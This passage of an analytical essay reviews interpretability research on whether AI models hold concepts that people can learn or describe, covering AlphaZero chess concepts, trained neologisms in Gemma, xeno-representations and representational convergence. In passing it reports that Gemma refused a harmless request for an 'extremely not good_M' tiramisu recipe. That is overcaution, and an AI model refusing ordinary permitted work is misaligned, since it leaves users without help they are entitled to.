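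A more serious weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves whenever a puzzle comes from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players this strong look for non-obvious moves anyway. That is plausible, but their experiment with student networks had a better safeguard, a comparison with networks trained on random positions. The same comparison would work with people if half the players studied random AlphaZero positions between the two tests. They call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept, which seems fair.

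One of the puzzles illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count, but White stands better because the advanced pawn has left the black king exposed. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares for sacrificing a pawn in front of its own king.

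Schut and colleagues say it is not immediately clear what these two plans have in common. Their best attempt is to describe the concept as using tactical tricks to exploit weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of pieces, but they warn that this may miss much of the idea. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. With so few puzzles, the improvement could be luck, but it is what one would expect if people can learn the concept from examples before anyone can describe it.

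### New words for machine concepts

A concept is awkward to discuss without a name, even after someone has learned it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines will need new words, or neologisms, for each other's concepts. A new word also helps guard against the confirmation bias discussed earlier. If researchers call a variable "sentiment", readers will assume that it works like human sentiment, whereas a label such as sentiment_M reminds them that it probably doesn't.

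The new words need a useful level of detail. People would almost never need a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues similarly consider a complete account of a network's mechanisms too detailed, and tests of its behaviour alone too general.

The paper shows how this might work by adding a new word to a language model's vocabulary and training only that word's embedding vector. Each training example has a prompt containing the new word, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training adjusts the vector so that the model favours the preferred response. Because the other weights stay frozen, the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

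They tried this with Gemma, a language model from Google. In the first experiment, a new version of the word "ensure" meant meeting a requested length. Gemma never met the length on the test instructions when asked for 400 to 600 words or for 600 to 1,000, but many of its answers did when the instructions used the new word.

The second word stood for variety. Hewitt and colleagues tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Ten random guesses would include the right number 69 percent of the time. Gemma nearly always says 5 or 7, so even with 100 guesses it had only about a 20 percent chance of finding the number. The new word increased that chance considerably.

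Both of these words convey a human concept to the machine. Only the third experiment tried to convey a machine concept to people, which is the direction that matters for the objection. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a word, good_M, to favour the answers it had scored highest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good_M", Gemma produced an effusive one. It refused to give a recipe that was "extremely not good_M", although the training had never included "not good_M". On average, Gemma scored "extremely good_M" answers 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good_M" answers 3.2.

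The result shows that a trained word can combine with ordinary ones, but it is weaker evidence about machine concepts. Hewitt and colleagues give no average for ordinary answers, so much of the difference could come from refusals, to which Gemma often gave the lowest scores. No participant had to learn what good_M meant and apply it to new answers. The researchers also used plain English to describe what they learned about Gemma's preferences.

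This last point favours a view that Hewitt and colleagues argue against, that existing words are enough if the descriptions are long enough. They concede that a long description may be possible for any concept, but reply that relying on long descriptions would stifle communication. Without "house", for example, there would be no "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words, but the concession weakens the claim in their title. If a long description is always possible, people can understand AI with their existing vocabulary, only less efficiently.

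Some researchers expect the differences between human and machine concepts to disappear as models grow, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that they are more likely to widen once machines outperform people. They add that nobody can reason about why one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes changes the response drastically. To those who want a complete map of a network's circuits, they point out that a full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* has not been enough to understand the worm. They also disagree with rejecting abstraction altogether, because an explanation has to leave out some detail and nobody wants one in terms of the atoms in the chips.

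Hewitt and colleagues also note that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it. A word helps only if the learner can grasp the concept with some guidance, which is why Schut and colleagues recruited world champions.

### More distinctions than descriptions

Machines might have some concepts that no person could understand. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider whether language models use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, which they call "xeno-representations". They support the idea with a counting argument.

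If the possible states of one layer of a network are idealised as an infinite set, every subset is a possible distinction between the states inside it and the states outside. Finite descriptions, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, can be put in a numbered list, shortest first. Georg Cantor proved that the subsets of an infinite set can't all be put in such a list. There are therefore more possible distinctions than descriptions, so some distinctions have no finite description.

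Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a layer has a finite number of states, N, and 2ᴺ possible distinctions. Each distinction has a description, if only a list of the states it includes, but most of these descriptions are too long to write down. Ten activations of 16 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰ states, or about 10⁴⁸, and describing a typical distinction among them takes about 10⁴⁸ bits.

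The mathematics is correct, but it covers every distinction that could be drawn, and a trained model uses very few of them. Pierucci and colleagues say that which ones a model uses is an empirical question. The argument does not support the idea that models use indescribable distinctions. Any distinction that a network computes has a finite description, because the network's weights, together with a rule such as "variable 12 exceeds 0.5", specify it exactly. For a model with eight billion weights of 16 bits each, that description takes about 10¹¹ bits, which is far too long to read but tiny compared with 10⁴⁸.

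What matters for interpretability is whether a much shorter description exists in terms that a person can grasp, and counting can't settle that.

### What the search leaves out

Pierucci and colleagues also make a stronger argument, that the methods researchers use to look for concepts are bound to find mostly familiar ones, whatever else a model contains. Probes need labels, network dissection compares units with a fixed list of concepts, and other methods start from a trait that someone has described in words. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but researchers usually judge their features by whether someone can label them. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens, and answer that researchers have mainly looked where they would find familiar concepts.

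This is a fair description of most of the studies in the earlier sections. The long list of human concepts found in models is therefore poor evidence against unfamiliar ones, and no evidence for them, because a biased search would produce the same list whether or not they exist.

A less biased search would start with the model. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for an internal structure that meets three conditions. It should recur across contexts, changing it should have specific effects that random changes of similar size do not have, and attempts to describe it should remain weak or inconsistent. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected cadence in a piece of music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a program. "Broken expectation" roughly describes all four, but the feature might represent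 something more exact.

The condition about descriptions is the weak one. A unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans, like the one in the discussion of DUNE, could recur reliably and affect the output, and people shown different examples would label it differently. But it only mixes familiar concepts. People may also fail to describe a concept because they have not worked on it for long enough. The chess concepts would have seemed indescribable if work had stopped before the grandmasters tried them.

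Trying to teach people a distinction is a better test of whether they can grasp it than trying to describe it. If another network could learn from a set of examples to apply the distinction to new cases, but people could not do so after long practice with the same examples, that would be good evidence that the distinction is beyond them. Schut and colleagues tried teaching concepts to both student networks and grandmasters, but they were looking for concepts that could be taught. Pierucci and colleagues outline their programme but do not report that anyone has found a xeno-representation.

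### Optimism as a conjecture

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that affect a model's behaviour but are fundamentally incomprehensible to people. Its Principle of Explanatory Optimism expresses the hope that few or none exist. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it.

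They offer no arguments that either form is true, and they leave the complexity class for others to define. They say that research on the inner workings of models needs at least the weak form to be true, because researchers can't explain a model whose important concepts they can't grasp. This makes it worth finding out whether the principle holds, but it isn't evidence that it does.

The best support they mention is an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can run, given enough time and memory, and perhaps minds that can explain things are universal in a similar sense. A person with enough paper could carry out every calculation in a network. But as the simple formula showed, someone can calculate an output without understanding what any variable means. The analogy therefore needs a notion of universality that applies to understanding, and nobody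 has supplied one yet. The principle also assumes that people have unlimited time and good tools. A doctor who has to decide today whether to overrule a model gains nothing from a concept that would take her ten years to learn.

Another problem with the weak form is that "most" can leave out the most important part. In the queen sacrifice, where one pawn stands decides whether White is winning or losing. Someone who understood everything about the position except that pawn would understand most of it and still choose the wrong move.

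### Do models converge?

There is some evidence that models are becoming more alike. Huh and others (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when some models learn from images and others from text. If human concepts reflect the same reality, the concepts of large models might approach ours.

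*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. Several common measures give two unrelated representations a score above zero, and the score rises with the ratio of variables to examples. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. Since larger models are both wider and deeper, they can look more alike without being more alike.

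To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so each picture had the wrong text, and recomputed the best match many times. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely exceeded. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. When similarity was measured with linear CKA, a standard measure of overall similarity, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45.

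A measure based on neighbours was much more robust. For each example, it takes the ten nearest examples in the vision model and the ten nearest in the language model, and counts how many appear in both lists. Unrelated models would share about 1 percent of these neighbours. The measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near each other but not on how far apart they are.

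*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, whereas the overall measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the examples by the shortest possible network of links, known as a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. Similarity on this measure also survived the correction and generally rose with the models' ability. When the lengths of the shared links also had to agree, similarity weakened at both the local and global scales. The paper concludes that models converge on relationships at both scales, and much less on distances.

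The new measure partly overlaps with the old one. The tree always includes the link from each example to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so some of the global agreement is local agreement counted again.

Agreement between models does not establish agreement with people, because two models could converge on a distinction for which nobody has a concept. Some of the evidence involves people indirectly, since people wrote most of the text that language models learn from. Pierucci and colleagues also mention a proposal that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match human brain responses. But comparing two models cannot test that proposal. As discussed under natural kinds, whether networks arrive at the same kinds as people do remains an open question.

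Even if a model and a person agreed on every item's neighbours, the model's variables might still mix the person's concepts, as in the earlier example of rotated axes for size and hue. The convergence results therefore suggest that models may share much structure with people, but they give no reason to expect individual variables to be readable.

### What a model can put into words

Recent work has also tried to separate the internal activity that a model can report from the rest. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gurnee and others (2026) use a method called the Jacobian Lens to find patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. They call these patterns J-space, which is only a specific part of the model's internal activity. They describe it as a form of global workspace, a term from theories of consciousness for information that is widely available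 within a mind.

Activity outside J-space is not necessarily alien to people, because it can fall outside simply by not leading to a report. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", and few of them can state the rule they are following, but they can understand it when a linguist states it. Some of a model's unreported activity may be just as familiar once someone has described it.

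A pattern inside J-space may not match a human concept either. A pattern that makes the word "sports" more likely may also encode gender, like the Steerling-8B variable discussed earlier. The lens identifies patterns through existing words, so a distinction that has no word could appear only through whatever familiar words it happened to make more likely. Natural language autoencoders have a similar limitation because they also describe activations in ordinary language.

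### A vocabulary that can grow

Marconato and colleagues compare a model's latent variables with the concepts a person has. Their two conditions apply to whatever list of concepts the person supplies, so they need no change if the person learns new ones. If a grandmaster learns a concept that matches one of AlphaZero's directions, the representation becomes better aligned with her concepts even though nobody has changed the model.

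But if she could add any concept, she could add "whatever variable 12 responds to", and every representation would count as aligned. The final round of puzzles in the grandmaster study suggests a way to prevent this. A new concept should count as hers only if she can apply it to cases she has not seen, without looking at the variable.

It also matters how much teaching a person needs to learn a machine concept. In the toy collection, someone who thinks in terms of size and colour could learn "an odd colour for its size" from a handful of examples, while an arbitrary code could take far more examples than anyone would study. Interpretability is then a matter of degree, and a researcher would have to say who can interpret a representation and after how much teaching. This also covers the case of the musician and the unlabelled knob.

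A learner who sees only a few examples can learn the wrong concept. Four puzzles fit AlphaZero's concept but also fit simpler rules, such as "prefer a quiet move to an attack", and a player who had learned only that rule might still have solved more puzzles than before. As with "green" and "grue", the test has to include cases where the likely misunderstandings give different answers from the intended concept.

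There may still be variables that nobody can learn, however good the teaching. The amended definition counts these as uninterpretable, which seems right because it concerns only what people can understand. Researchers do harm when they ignore such variables or give them the nearest familiar name. They could instead record where a variable is, when it is active and what happens when they change it. When explaining an output, they could also report how much of it depends on unlabeled variables, as Steerling-8B's design allows, so that readers know how much the explanation leaves out.
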